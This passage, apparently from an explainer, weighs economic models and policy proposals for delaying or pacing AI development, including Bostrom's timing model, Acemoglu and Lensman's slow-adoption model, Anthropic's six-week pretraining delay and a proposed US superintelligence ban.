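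These waiting times depend on Bostrom's values as well as the facts. When people value future years 3% less for each year of waiting, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. Old or ill people should generally want an earlier launch than young, healthy people. Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. A parent who cares about future grandchildren also has good reason to reject the paper's starting point.

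The modeled benefit is also probably too large and too quick. Death rates in the model fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, but Bostrom points out elsewhere in the paper that treatments discovered by slightly weaker systems would need long clinical trials, and a superintelligence's treatments might need them too.

For many starting levels of risk, Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Safety research should progress fastest during the pause, because researchers could test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. This is closer to a strict release standard than to halting AGI work until chatbots are reliable, which is nearly the opposite approach. The pause only works if the company can keep the finished system secure.

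### Adopting a technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models harms other than extinction, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to be a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back, much as schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

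In their numerical example, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (D − 1) × N/(ρ − g₁)]

- N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology.
- μ is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous.
- λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would appear, if there is going to be one.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N.
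- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.
- g₀ and g₁ are the yearly growth rates of the old and the new technology.

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance that a disaster occurs and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

Waiting helps because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. The probability of disaster, μ, falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 5% a year, which brings μ down to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

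In the slower of the two growth scenarios, the new technology produces about 13% more than the old one after 20 years. A sector where the damage would equal its output should switch at that point, because it needs a gain of only about 11% of the old output to justify switching. A sector where the damage would be twice its output needs a gain of about 27%, so it should wait. The last sectors should switch after about 40 years.

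If the new technology improves faster, the last sectors to adopt it should wait almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology keeps improving at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. They therefore make a case for slow adoption but don't address stopping research. Many of their numbers are guesses, and they warn readers to interpret the results with caution.

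These models also assume that how widely people use the technology doesn't affect how quickly they learn about its harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that if regulators learn mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially when people can reverse it. Grok's image editor fits neither assumption well. The public learned of the harm from the editor's release, but xAI could have found it by testing.

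Learning is also less important for harms that are already known, such as people making fake nudes. For these harms, the more useful part of the model is its explanation of why companies adopt the technology too fast, which is that they bear only part of the damage. Disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social network.

### Alternatives to a halt

Acemoglu and Lensman's first remedy is a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage that the company wouldn't otherwise bear. Liability has a similar effect without requiring officials to estimate the damage in advance. But it works poorly when a company can't pay for the harm it caused, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

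A uniform tax across sectors may not be enough, because companies would still adopt the most harmful uses first if those uses cost them least. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors can use the technology freely while high-risk ones have to wait. For generative AI, such a rule might allow coding assistants but hold back companion chatbots for children until the chatbots passed a safety test. It would address the harm directly without restricting research.

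Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would go further than a release standard. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block the training or internal use of a dangerous model as well as its sale. Companies would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

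An alternative is to develop protective technology before the dangerous kind. For present harms, this could mean citation checkers, filters that recognise edited photos of real people, and better ways to prove that a video is genuine. For future harms, it could mean methods for detecting deceptive models. Governments could fund this work without stopping anything else, and Jones's estimate of 1% of GDP suggests how much might be worth spending. But protective research can also help attackers. For example, someone could use a program that detects fake images to train a generator to evade it.

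In the simple comparison, all three alternatives could provide the repair without the two years of lost benefits. A delay is still better if the alternatives don't work, and governments have been slow to make them work. Companies may also do the repairs sooner when they have no new model to launch. These are reasonable arguments for a delay, but they depend on how companies and governments behave rather than on AGI.

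### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. The reasons given did not include hallucination, deepfakes or copyright.

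Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Doing this throughout the period of rapid progress that the forecasters expect would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

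A short delay may still be worthwhile because little is lost. If it postpones benefits by three days as well, the loss in the simple comparison is about 0.08 units, which even a tiny improvement in safety would outweigh. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be presenting a natural gap as a pause. Another commenter noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That move could matter more for reducing harm than the timing of the pause.

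Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected in September that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei compares outside evaluators with bank inspectors, but banks take inspectors seriously because the government can punish banks. Karpf also points out that Amodei's concern hadn't led him to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation.

### Rivals who carry on

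Suppose a company with a fifth of the market stops developing new models and its rivals supply them instead. The delay then prevents no new harm, and the public loses no benefits. The company can still repair its existing products, which is worth up to 4 units in the simple comparison, a fifth of the original 20. The public gains a little, but the company may lose its customers, so voluntary delays are likely to be short.

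In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) reports that after Amodei called for slower progress in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly added their names and the White House pushed back.

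Which company leads matters more for catastrophic risk. The commenter who noted Anthropic's staff moves gives an example in which things go well 80% of the time if a careful company leads and 60% if another does. In that case, the careful company would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The arithmetic is correct, but every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, none of them slows down.

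Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland sees the short lead as a reason to pause, because making superintelligence safe would probably take many years. In Lifland's view, the United States should pause AI research now to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, it should resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

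This disagreement has little to do with chatbots' present faults. An American company could still fix its image editor if China led in AI. Competition is a much stronger reason to oppose a long halt than to oppose spending more on repairs.

### A legal ban and the models already released

A law would bind every company in a country at once. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

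As the title of Reason's article suggests, defining the banned systems is a serious difficulty. If the precursor traits include abilities that current models have, a bill against superintelligence could also remove products people already use. If they don't, the law would leave the sources of most present harms in place. An American law also wouldn't bind developers abroad. Bostrom lists further ways a pause could go wrong, such as a national security exemption that pushes AI work into the military, or a build-up of better chips that leads to a sudden leap when the pause ends.

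No delay can recall models that people have already downloaded. If half of the existing harm comes from those models, companies would have to halve the harm from products they still control to cut the total by a quarter. To reduce the harm from downloaded models, governments would have to act against the people who misuse them and the sites that spread the results.
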